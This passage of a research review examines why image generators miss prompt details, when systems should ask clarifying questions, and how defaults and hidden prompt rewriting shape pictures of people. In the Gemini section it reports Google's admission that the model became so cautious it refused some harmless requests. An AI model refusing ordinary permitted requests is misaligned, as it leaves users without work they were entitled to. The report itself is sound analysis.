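The largest gain, 19.1 points, was for landmarks in the wrong material, such as Machu Picchu made of clay. SD 2.1 gained nothing on the same prompts. On general prompts, the method made almost no difference. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 81.9 on the altered objects without the method, though it drew a pentagon-shaped figure when asked for a pentagon-shaped Moon.

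Won and colleagues also argue that *c<sub>f</sub>* cannot contain more information about the prompt than *c<sub>h</sub>*, because the encoder calculates *c<sub>f</sub>* from *c<sub>h</sub>* (the data processing inequality). But the two could contain the same information, so this argument cannot show that the encoder lost the word "knitted". The experiments support the narrower claim that a stronger signal from individual words helps SD 3.0 override a familiar appearance. This fits Spingarn and colleagues' finding that such image networks rely mainly on individual words and their order.

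### Words that come later in the prompt

In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (October 2026) looked for signs inside CLIP that a generator would leave something out. They examined 220 images made from prompts such as "a brown boat and a blue cat". The second object's colour or other property was missing or wrong much more often than the first's. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each word's embedding contains information from the words before it but not from those after it. Later words' embeddings therefore contain more information from the rest of the prompt.

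To measure how diffuse an embedding is, Hong and colleagues calculated its entropy. For a list of *d* numbers *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>d</sub>*,

$$p_j = \frac{|c_j|}{\sum_k |c_k|}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

*H* is 0 if a single number carries all the weight and 1 if the weight is spread evenly. For example, (8, 1, 0, 1) has an entropy of 0.46, and (3, 2, 3, 2) has 0.99. Words had higher entropy when they came later in the prompt, even when the researchers compared the same nouns in both positions. The difference was tiny, averaging 0.0033 in one of the encoders, but consistent. Entropy was also higher for words that the generator drew wrongly or left out.

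High-entropy embeddings lie closer to a direction common to all of CLIP's embeddings. When Hong and colleagues rotated the embeddings towards that direction, the share of lost objects and properties rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away from it lowered the share to 22.3%, while rotations of the same size in random directions had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the encoding changed.

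Their second finding concerns which property belongs to which object. Blocking attention to a property word in CLIP's first layer made the generator lose that property 58.5 percentage points more often. The same block in a middle layer added only one point. Blocking attention to grammatical words in the first layer changed the encoding 8.4 times as much but added only 1.5 points.

Attention in the first layer also seemed to identify the right pairs, but much of this apparent success came from the distance between words. In one version of CLIP, a randomly chosen correct pair ("blue" and "cat") had a higher attention score than a randomly chosen wrong pair ("brown" and "cat") 98% of the time. A property usually stands next to its object, and nearby words tend to get more attention anyway. After Hong and colleagues removed the effect of distance, the figure fell to 65%, not far above the 50%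 expected by chance.

TIE uses both signals to adjust the embeddings once, before drawing begins. It strengthens the diffuse ones, pulls each property towards its object and pushes it away from the other objects. A vision-language model scored the results out of 100:

| Generator | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 59.4 → 70.0 | 50.7 → 56.3 | 59.6 → 67.0 | 62.5 → 63.2 | 44.4 → 45.8 |
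| SD3.5 Medium | 78.4 → 79.4 | 59.3 → 61.2 | 74.6 → 76.0 | 66.1 → 65.9 | 49.7 → 49.9 |
| SD3.5 Large | 77.7 → 78.3 | 61.2 → 61.9 | 75.2 → 75.5 | 68.4 → 69.3 | 50.5 → 51.5 |

Repairing CLIP's embeddings raised the scores of SDXL, which depends entirely on CLIP, by 5 to 11 points on colour, shape and texture. The repair does little for the newer SD3.5 generators, which also use T5. The large version gained only 0.3 to 1 point in any category. T5 may not be the whole reason, because SD3.5 also started from higher scores.

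### Right in words, wrong in pictures

A multimodal model can answer the same question in words or with a picture. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using 646 questions. One asks the model either to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or to draw him. On questions about world knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was right 94.6% of the time in words and 62.6% in pictures. On reasoning questions, the figures were 61.3% and 30.5%.

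Some of this difference is unsurprising, since drawing a recognisable Gabriel García Márquez is harder than naming him. Text answers were not always more accurate, though. Bagel, an open model, correctly followed instructions to change an image in 75.7% of its pictures but only 59.2% of its text answers.

Training experiments give better evidence that the two abilities are separate. Wang and colleagues taught three open models about 100 new or deliberately false facts, for example that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. Training on text answers changed the models' answers but barely changed their pictures, and training on pictures barely changed their answers.

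In *GIR-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the ability to draw a thing from the ability to work out what to draw. They prompted models either with the name of a thing, such as the Charging Bull statue in New York, or with a description that identified it without naming it. Every model they compared drew things better from the name, so the pictures drawn from descriptions understated how well the models could draw many of these things.

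If the difficulty is getting from the description to the name, writing the name down first should help. Niu, Jin and colleagues tested this with small puzzles in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025). One prompt asked for 3 − 2 erasers. They kept every answer below seven so that trouble with drawing many objects would not affect the results. The model Bagel averaged 3% when it drew immediately and 51% when it reasoned in words first.

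Niu and colleagues then trained Bagel on pictures it had made after reasoning, leaving out the reasoning. On the easiest sums, its success without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29%. On harder puzzles, which used chains of arbitrary rules, similar training at first taught it to draw the same object every time, because that was right half the time. Starting with easy puzzles and moving to harder ones worked better.

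Reasoning in words can still leave most of the problem unsolved. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, gave eight open models prompts that require a deduction, such as a story in which someone takes off a hat that should then be missing from the picture. The models reason and then write a final description of the image. Yang and colleagues varied how much of this text a model could use while drawing. These are Bagel's results on 500 prompts:

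| What Bagel draws from | Correct images |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | 6.6% |
| The prompt, its reasoning and its final description | 17.8% |
| Its final description alone | 62.6% |
| A correct description, checked by people | 69.6% |

Bagel's reasoning was right 93.4% of the time, and replacing its description with a correct one raised the share of correct images by only seven points. Removing the prompt and the reasoning raised it by almost 45. Repeating the description eight times lowered it by only six points, so the length of the text was not the main problem. While drawing, Bagel gave the reasoning more than half as much attention as the description, so the discarded steps may have interfered with the conclusion. The remaining 30% of images were wrong even with a correct description, which suggests that the fault was in the drawing, except where the automated judge was mistaken.

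This also explains why, in Li and colleagues' results, reasoning before drawing raised Bagel's scores for quantities and layout but lowered its score for writing the right words in the image from 16% to 12%. In one example, Bagel correctly worked out that the words were "I Have a Dream" but failed to draw them. It succeeded when it received only its own expanded prompt, so it could write the words, but the surrounding text had interfered. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on such wording was 11% when all the text was provided and 86% with the description alone.

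Outsiders cannot run the same test on OpenAI's or Google's closed models. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that the best of 58 systems, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, succeeded on 56.6% of edits that require reasoning. Recent models preserved appearances well but were worse at showing the right result, and the researchers concluded that reasoning was the bottleneck. However, they graded the reasoning from the finished image, so a model that worked out the right answer and drew it badly would get the same low mark as one that worked out the wrong answer.

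### What a successful repair proves

A better encoding may make up for an image network that gives too little weight to the prompt, even if nothing was wrong with the original encoding.

Won and colleagues' method is open to this objection. They found that adding the first layer makes the layout settle later, so it might help by keeping the usual image of Saturn from forming too early rather than by restoring lost information. They compared several ways of adding the first layer, but always took it from the same prompt. Taking it from an unrelated prompt would separate the two explanations. If that helped just as much, the extra information about glass could not be the reason.

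Images from prompts that clash with a familiar association can also be improved without changing the encoder. Researchers did this for a wolf at midday by starting the picture with a prompt for a dog. If repairs at two different stages correct the same kind of error, we can't tell from either repair where the error began.

The rotation test in *TIE* is harder to dismiss, because random changes of the same size did almost nothing. It shows that the direction of an embedding affects what the generator leaves out. But the problem may be a mismatch between the encoder and the image network, even if each works well enough alone. Developers usually train the encoder first and then build an image network around it. *ORCA* (2026) argues that encoders preserve which property belongs to which object, but in a form shaped by language, and that training gives the image network little direct reward for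 learning to use that information.

### Which advance would address which fault

| The fault | How to recognise it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The encoding weakens a word or ties it to the wrong object | Probes fail, and a targeted change to the encoding corrects the image | A richer encoding |
| The image network ignores a distinction that the encoding contains | Probes succeed, but the image is still wrong | Training the image network to use the encoding |
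| A familiar appearance overrides the requested one | The same wording works for ordinary objects but not for famous ones | Training images of unusual combinations |
| Other text distracts the model from its own correct description | The description works when the model receives nothing else | Drawing from the description alone |
| The model can draw a detail but often gets it wrong | Some attempts succeed and others fail | Checking and redrawing |

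Richer encodings have probably already brought much of their benefit, since the gains from repairing CLIP nearly disappear in SD3.5. Generators have more to gain from using the encoding better, though there is still little evidence for specific methods. *ORCA* trains the image network to match the internal representations of a vision model. One of its generators reached 29% on GenEval, beating the best competing method with half the training, but current generators score far higher. Developers would have to make training images of combinations such as a glass Saturn, perhaps with a stronger generator, because no photos of them exist.

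A model can often recognise an error that it could not avoid drawing, so checking uses its understanding to correct its pictures. In Kim, Oh and colleagues' *FiRe* (2026), a single model draws a picture, splits the prompt into details, checks the picture for each one and edits the parts that are wrong. Two rounds of correction raised its score on GenEval++ from 37.9% to 49.1%. Two rounds with Janus-R1, an earlier system that judges the picture as a whole, took its score from 29.0% to 28.5%. The systems were also trained differently, but the comparison suggests that a check has to be specific to be useful. A version of FiRe with longer training rose from 59.1% to 68.4% in the first round but only to 68.6% in the second, so it either missed or could not fix most of the remaining errors.

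## Should a system guess what was left unsaid, or ask?

A system that checks its picture against the prompt may catch the café owner's sugar cubes but not the wrong china, which the prompt doesn't mention. To get the china right, the system has to guess what the owner wants or ask.

Anyone who knows enough about the world can infer some unstated details from the words. If a prompt describes a cork and an iron nail in a bucket of water, the cork should float and the nail should sink, and asking would waste the user's time. Other details, such as the colour of the café's china, are private in Peng's sense, so only the user can supply them.

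### Details that the words imply

Han, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words and Pixels*, tested 17 generators on PicWorld, a set of 1,100 prompts with unstated consequences. Half of the prompts concern the physical world, such as a chocolate bar left on the dashboard of a hot car. Another 200 require knowledge of subjects such as molecules and cultural symbols. The remaining 350 require logic or common sense, such as inferring that an open wet umbrella on a wooden floor should have a puddle around it.

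A language model lists what a correct picture must show, and a vision-language model checks the picture for each item. A quarter of the score out of 10 depends on whether the stated things are present, half on physics and logic, and a quarter on finer detail. One serious physics error cuts the physics and logic part to 1. If a picture shows the cork, the nail and the bucket, but the nail floats, it might get 10 for contents, 1 for physics and logic, and 5 for detail, or 4.25 overall.

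| Generator | Overall | Melting, boiling and freezing | Cause and effect | Scientific concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.46 | 4.65 | 3.45 | 3.14 |
| Bagel | 4.71 | 5.24 | 3.95 | 1.99 |
| Bagel, reasoning before it draws | 5.15 | 6.26 | 5.03 | 2.61 |
| DALL-E 3 | 5.82 | 5.59 | 5.16 | 6.33 |
| Nano Banana | 6.35 | 6.33 | 5.97 | 7.68 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 6.46 | 6.75 | 6.19 | 7.11 |

Han and colleagues suspect that the commercial systems lead partly because a language model first rewrites the prompt and adds the puddle to the description. They did not test this, but the two rows for Bagel offer some support, since the model did better on cause and effect when it reasoned in words before drawing.

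Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a more direct test in *KnowVis*. Their benchmark has 1,622 narrow cases, each about a single point of knowledge, and 550 open-ended ones. They ran ten generators on 240 of the narrow cases and passed a picture only if it met every requirement. Nano Banana 2 did best. Midjourney V7 made attractive pictures but often got the facts wrong. The generators usually drew the right objects but had more trouble with labels and with the relations between objects.

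The researchers then rewrote the 240 prompts to state the relevant facts as visual instructions. The pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8%, or from 65 prompts to 98. For prompts that required the generator to recall an unnamed fact, the rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%, but these percentages fit a group of only three prompts, so the doubling means little. The overall gain is more convincing and suggests that generators can draw some facts that they don't use on their own. Still, about 59% of the pictures failed even when the prompt stated the facts, so adding knowledge to the prompt solves only part of the problem.

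### Defaults that change with the model

Text models also fill gaps without asking. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements that a developer might have, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. A travel adviser, for instance, might need to warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and left out the other ten.

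In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. The 41.1% figure combines requirements that are common sense with others that are one developer's preference.

A model that guesses correctly may also stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. These models are now old, and the study did not cover images. But image generators have defaults too, so a café owner who reuses a prompt after an update could get a picture of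 tea with milk in it.

As prompts listed more requirements, the models followed each one less reliably, and accuracy fell by up to 19%. A better method than stating every requirement was to test which ones a model already met and state only some of the others. This improved accuracy by about 4.8% on average and could shorten prompts by 43%. A system that asks questions also has to choose which ones to ask, because users have limited patience.

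### What a question is worth

Decision theorists have a measure for this choice, called the *value of information*. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) traces it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. The value of a question is how much better the result should be, on average, if the system hears the answer before it acts. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it in a way that amounts to

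$$V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\, B(h, a, o) \;-\; B(h)$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is a possible question and *o* is an answer the user might give, with probability *P*. *B* is the system's estimate of how well its best attempt would serve the user, given the information in the brackets. The first term averages *B* over the possible answers, and *B*(*h*) is the estimate if the system acts now.

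Suppose the café owner's picture can earn up to 100 points, and we subtract 3 points for the owner's effort in reading and answering each question. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Question | Points at stake | The system's estimate | Expected points from guessing | Value of asking | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the china? | 20 | White 60%, blue 25%, green 15% | 12 | 8 | +5 |
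| Which way should the handle point? | 2 | Left 50%, right 50% | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Should the cup stand upright? | 50 | Yes 99% | 49.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Only the question about the china is worth asking. The system is unsure which way the handle should point, but this hardly matters. The cup's position matters a great deal, but the system is almost certain of it already. The system must also count the burden of asking, or it would have no reason to stop. If its estimates are sound, the value of a question is never below zero, because the system can always ignore the answer.

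A question can also be useful because its answer shows what to ask next. "What is the picture for?" settles few details by itself, but if the user answers "our menu", the format becomes worth asking about.

The weak point is the system's estimate. If the system were 95% sure the china was white, it would expect 19 of the 20 points from guessing. Asking would add only 1 point, so the system would draw white china without checking. A system that relies on what most people want is therefore least likely to consult the people whose wishes are unusual.

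### Training a system to ask

M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask useful questions without giving it explicit estimates like these. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs and had another model split each one into at least 20 details. They then hid between 1 and 15 of the details, with a higher chance of hiding important ones, and turned the rest into an ordinary request.

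A language model played the user. It had the full description but was supposed to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. After asking its questions, it wrote a description for an image generator, and a judge checked which of the hidden details the description contained. The assistant's reward was the share it had recovered:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

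For each of the *k* hidden details, *w* is its weight, and *c* is 1 if the description includes the detail and 0 otherwise. In training, every weight was 1, so a description that included seven of ten hidden details scored 0.7.

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request. Training reinforced what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged what it did in the others. If the assistant guessed in all 32 attempts that the grass was green, that detail raised every score equally and had no effect on training. The assistant therefore learned mostly from questions that brought out more than the others did.

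The table shows the share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests. When the assistant asked questions, it asked one per hidden detail.

| | Before training | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Simulated user answers every question | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

Before training, asking questions recovered only about 13 percentage points more than guessing did, so just telling a model to ask may achieve little. Training made little difference when the assistant could not ask questions, so it had learned to question people, not just to guess better.

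Part of the gain came from longer questions, which can cover several details. In these tests the trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average. In another test, the assistants chose how many questions to ask. The trained ones recovered 45 to 58 points more than the untrained one, but only 6 to 17 points more after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the amount of text. That adjustment probably understates the benefit of training, because knowing that something is missing is part of the skill, and the untrained assistant rarely asked anything.

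M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people, in 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Each person did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the one trained on patient users.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
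| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the picture made after the questions with one made from the participant's first prompt. The gain nearly doubled, but both figures are small on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. The participants' first prompts were already long, with a median of 74 words, so they left less to ask about than the café owner's did.

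M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner with the trained assistant because they felt they had communicated enough. Longer questions may also have discouraged them. The study did not establish that people were happier with the pictures. Participants also had the target in front of them, as in Jahani and colleagues' copying task, so they could look up the answer to any question.

### Questions in words and in pictures

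Another approach is to show users the system's guesses. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had a language model convert each prompt into a *belief graph*. The graph shows the things that might appear in the picture, their properties and the relations between them, with a probability and an importance score for each. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might give a 35% chance of a fork and a 9% chance that the food is American. Users can correct the graph directly instead of waiting for the system to ask a question.

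The researchers compared three ways of choosing questions. The first multiplied each item's importance by its entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the options) and asked about the item with the highest result. The second gave the graph to a language model, which wrote the question. The third gave a language model only the conversation and instructions to avoid repetition, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant and make the question easy to answer. Simulated users answered 15 questions about a target image, and VQAScore measured how well the final picture matched a full description of the target.

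| Target images | No questions | Importance × entropy | Language model with the graph | Language model with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Photographs and cartoons | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Artistic and design images | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The system that chose its questions without the graph did best every time. Hahn and colleagues found that the graph's importance scores were sometimes poor, and the first system once asked whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. The best-performing system also asked open questions such as "What else is present in the image?" These draw out a lot of information, but they are harder to answer, and a simulated user does not tire of them as a person might.

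People who ranked the pictures put one from a question-asking system first in more than 80% of cases, but three of the four pictures in each comparison came from such systems, so random choices would have given 75%. In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91% thought clarifying questions could help them, but they were judging the idea rather than a system they had used for their own work.

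Wen and colleagues also multiply importance by entropy, but their system asks with pictures. When someone requests an app icon for hiking, the system asks what the main element should be and shows a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The pictures are generated from the same starting noise, so they differ mainly in the feature being asked about. The user clicks on one or types another answer. A panel lists the choices so far, which the user can edit before the system turns them into a prompt.

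Multiplying importance by entropy is a shortcut for estimating the value of a question, but it can rank questions differently from the full calculation. For the café, with entropy measured in bits, it gives about 27 for the china, 4 for whether the cup is upright and 2 for the handle. The full calculation also ranks the china first, but it puts the handle second. The shortcut also leaves out the burden of asking, so the user has to decide when to stop the questions.

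In tests with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks, Wen and colleagues measured how closely the generated pictures resembled reference images. The original prompts scored 0.47 and automatically rewritten ones 0.51. Asking questions raised the score to 0.60 when a language model chose them freely and to 0.61 when they were chosen with the shortcut. The margins of error were wide, but most of the improvement seems to come from asking at all, and the formula for choosing questions seems to add little.

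The researchers then gave 128 people a design task, such as a logo or a dream interior, and let them decide what they wanted. Half used the picture questions, and half wrote and revised their own prompts. A questionnaire asked how well the system had helped them express and achieve what they envisioned. The total score was 21.8 out of 28 with the picture questions, 19.8% higher than the 18.2 without them.

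People who answered questions also requested fewer finished images, 4.9 on average compared with 8.1. But they answered more than ten questions each, with several pictures per question, so the system may well have drawn more pictures in total. The two groups reported similar workloads, with no statistically significant difference. Participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful.

This study is better evidence about real wishes than the one with photographs because participants brought their own ideas. But it relies on what they reported, and nobody else could check the pictures against what they had in mind.

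### What asking costs

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or piece by piece over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces. The models tended to guess the missing details early, propose a full answer, and then rely too much on that answer after the user had supplied the real details.

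Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is spread over several turns, though not in every case. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) found an average drop of 36 percentage points across eight models, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or above on coding tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that models lost up to about 30% of their original accuracy when users changed what they wanted along the way. Training can help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to perform in a conversation as they would with all the information at once, and they reached 92% to 100% of that level.

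The image systems that ask questions combine the answers into one new prompt, so the image generator never has to follow the conversation. The language model that writes the prompt still does, and it may have particular trouble with rejected suggestions. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, accuracy dropped by about 8 points when a user considered a change and turned it down, a larger drop than when the user accepted it. If a system asks the café owner about a saucer and the owner says no, the new prompt should leave out the word "saucer", because "no saucer" could put one in the picture.

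People also run out of patience. When M R and colleagues let their simulated users stop answering at any point, the assistant trained with patient users recovered 69% of the hidden details instead of 78%. A version trained with impatient users, meant to learn to ask its best questions first, recovered only 66%.

An assistant can also stop asking questions too early. When the trained assistants decided for themselves when to stop, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Their training had fixed the number of questions in advance and included no penalty for taking up the user's time, so they had no chance to learn when another question was worth asking.

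Telling a system how busy the user is can affect how well it does a task. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks with missing information. The model passed 56% of the checks when the instructions described the user as a busy executive, compared with 65% when they described a supervisor. It gained more from each question it asked the executive, though, which suggests it skipped some of the less useful ones.

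Questions can also change what people want. One participant in the study by Wen and colleagues had never thought about lighting, but wrote that after "seeing the options, I definitely had a preference". Another began with a 21-word request for a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds, the prompt was 160 words long and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture.

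This may be what an undecided user needs. It could also turn a detail that the user didn't care about into a requirement, because the system asked for a choice. Someone who sees five kinds of lighting will probably pick one of them. Participants in the study typed their own answer only 4.6% of the time. Either the options covered what they wanted or clicking was easier than typing. Researchers could find out which by showing different options to people with the same task. If people's stated preferences changed with the options, the questions would be creating at least some of those preferences.

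### Sketches, comments and edits

Users can also supply missing details without answering questions. OpenAI's drawing tool, for example, accepts a rough layout of a room or the outline of an outfit, along with a description of the style. The café owner could draw a circle inside a larger one to show a cup and saucer from above, which specifies the camera angle without photographic terms. Sketches can be ambiguous too, because the system has to work out whether a wobbly line is deliberate.

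Users can also write less by placing a comment directly on the picture. If the comment is on a cup, they can write "make this blue" without naming the cup. OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better at keeping earlier changes through a series of edits, but the announcement gives no error rates.

Asking is worth less when users can easily correct mistakes. According to *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, most earlier work on clarifying questions neglects what a system can learn from corrections after it has acted. Suppose the café owner can fix the colour of the china afterwards, but describing the mistake and waiting takes 5 points off the score. If the system draws white china without asking, it has a 60% chance of scoring 20 points and a 40% chance of scoring 15 after the correction, for an average of 18. That is now slightly better than asking first,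 which scores 20 points minus 3 for the question, or 17.

If the penalty for a correction were 10 points, perhaps because each edit also disturbed the background, drawing first would average 16 and the question would again be worth asking. The two choices are equally good at a penalty of 7.5 points. This calculation leaves out that a draft lets the owner check the china, the background and the angle at once. But an owner who fixates on the draft may ask only for small repairs.

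Corrections work only for mistakes that the user notices. The café owner will see immediately that the china is the wrong colour, but a teacher who asks for a diagram of light passing through a lens may not notice that the rays bend the wrong way. If the teacher doesn't know which way they should bend, neither a question nor an editing tool will help, so the system has to get that kind of detail right by itself.

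## Who decides what the prompt leaves open?

Most details of a picture never come up in a question or a correction. If the café owner asks for "a customer drinking tea", the picture has to show someone of a particular age, sex and skin colour, and the owner may accept whoever appears without thinking about it. Those details can come from patterns in the training data, from words the company adds to the prompt, or from what the model makes up.

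### The person nobody described

*I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1's default person with what people expected. The researchers generated 50 images from the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person". In late 2023, 133 people each chose 20 of the images and arranged them in eight rows, starting with the one closest to what they expected the generator to produce. The researchers also calculated how similar each image was to the other 49 to find which were most typical of the generator's output.

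The two images that appeared most often in the top two rows ranked only 40th and 38th for typicality. Of the 133 people, 39 put the third most typical image last, compared with about three expected by chance. People agreed much less about what they expected than about what they didn't. Even the image that appeared most often in the top two rows was placed first by only 14 people.

The gap may be smaller than these rankings suggest. The typicality scores ran only from 0.67 to 0.83, so an image ranked 40th was not much less typical than the top-ranked images. Participants also judged what they expected from Stable Diffusion, which is not always what they wanted. Someone who had often seen it draw white men might expect another white man and still be disappointed.

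Interviews with 14 users give a better idea of what people wanted, though the sample is too small to show how common their reactions are. Each user looked at images generated from prompts that matched their own nationality or gender. A British woman expected the images of a person from the UK to include both men and women, but saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent did not identify with any of the Canadians shown. For "a woman from Venezuela", eight of the 50 images were black squares, which Stable Diffusion displays when its filter classes a picture as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The Venezuelan woman who saw them was furious because nothing in the prompt called for such pictures.

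A man from an Indian city was more forgiving. He thought it made sense for the pictures to show rural people, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had hoped one or two of the 50 would resemble him. If a third of a country's people live in cities, a random sample of 50 would include about 17 city dwellers, while a generator that always draws the most common case would include none.

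Newer commercial models also have strong defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that most users would treat as interchangeable, each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each model produced 400 images per prompt. Face-analysis software classed 96.4% of the 3,200 people as white. The table shows the share it classed as men.

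| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The software's mistakes and its limit of two gender categories can hardly explain a fall from 99% to 28% when "a human being" becomes "someone". The two models also lean in opposite directions, so their defaults must depend on something that OpenAI and Google did differently. Balestri could test the models only from outside, and so could not tell whether the cause was the training images, later tuning or hidden changes to the prompt.

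### Words the company adds

The now-retired DALL-E 3 is the best-documented case of hidden changes to prompts. In the forum post *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, a developer described sending it the prompt "images of ducks" and finding an unfamiliar field in the reply, labelled as the revised prompt. The three words had become a detailed description of a serene scene. According to Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, a language model rewrote prompts to produce "more diverse and higher-quality images while maintaining intent".

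Those aims can conflict. Diverse images don't help a user who wants four similar pictures of one duck. Yet instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT required it to write four captions "as diverse as possible" unless the user specified a number. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*. If it was genuine, OpenAI had adopted something close to Hutchinson and colleagues' proposal to answer an ambiguous prompt with varied images.

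Rewriting also served purposes that had little to do with the user's wishes. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* described how ChatGPT could remove an apparently accidental rule violation from a prompt and then draw the rest. OpenAI said in *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* that it had also taken steps to improve demographic representation. Someone looking at the finished picture could not tell whether a detail was there to improve the composition, comply with a rule or make the people more varied. Developers could read the revised prompt, but the users of their apps saw it only if the developers displayed it.

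A similar aim led to a well-known failure at Google. In February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, using the generator Imagen 2, and paused the feature three weeks later. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported complaints that Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. He said the tuning did not allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He also said that, separately, the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

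Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and did not mention rewritten prompts, so the episode is evidence about company defaults in general. The default was defensible for prompts about football players. It failed on historical prompts because Google treated ethnicity as unspecified when the prompt did not mention it, even though a reader who knows the period could infer roughly who should appear.

Services still only partly disclose how they change prompts. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* tells developers that the service revises a prompt to improve quality and add safety guidance before generating an image. This general notice would not tell the café owner which words the service had added to a particular request.

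Chat systems can also fill gaps with stored information about the user. In October 2026 OpenAI added a section on context to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the section's advice. The model should use past conversations without overgeneralising from them or overriding the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. The café owner would then not have to describe the blue china every time. But if the model silently used stored details of last year's china, the owner could not tell where the mistake came from.

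### A sign nobody requested

The "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" road sign in the picture Willison posted in April 2026 is harder to attribute. The prompt said that the horse, the astronaut and the cycling pelican should look very chaotic but just manage to stay balanced. ChatGPT Images 2.0 added the sign, a police car in pursuit and a falling slice of pizza. "Very chaotic" arguably covers the car and the pizza, but it does not cover the sign, which reads like a comment on the person who made the request.

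The sign might have come from the image model or from a plan written before the drawing began, and outsiders cannot tell which. Unlike a default person or the stock pictures that Midjourney returned for unknown words, the sign was not needed to complete the picture. A company could therefore tell its model not to add such things, but the model would still have to choose a face when asked for a picture of a customer.

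### Six things a system could follow

Whether a model should add details that the prompt leaves out depends on what the model should be faithful to. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible answers for AI systems in general. Suppose the café owner, still working on the menu, types "a typical customer enjoying our tea".

| What the system follows | Whom it might draw | Gabriel's main objection |
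|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Anyone who fits the words | A literal result can defeat the purpose of the request |
| Expressed intentions | Someone who suits a menu, if that is what the owner meant | People can intend things that are misguided or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Someone like the people in pictures the owner kept before | Many different wishes fit the same behaviour |
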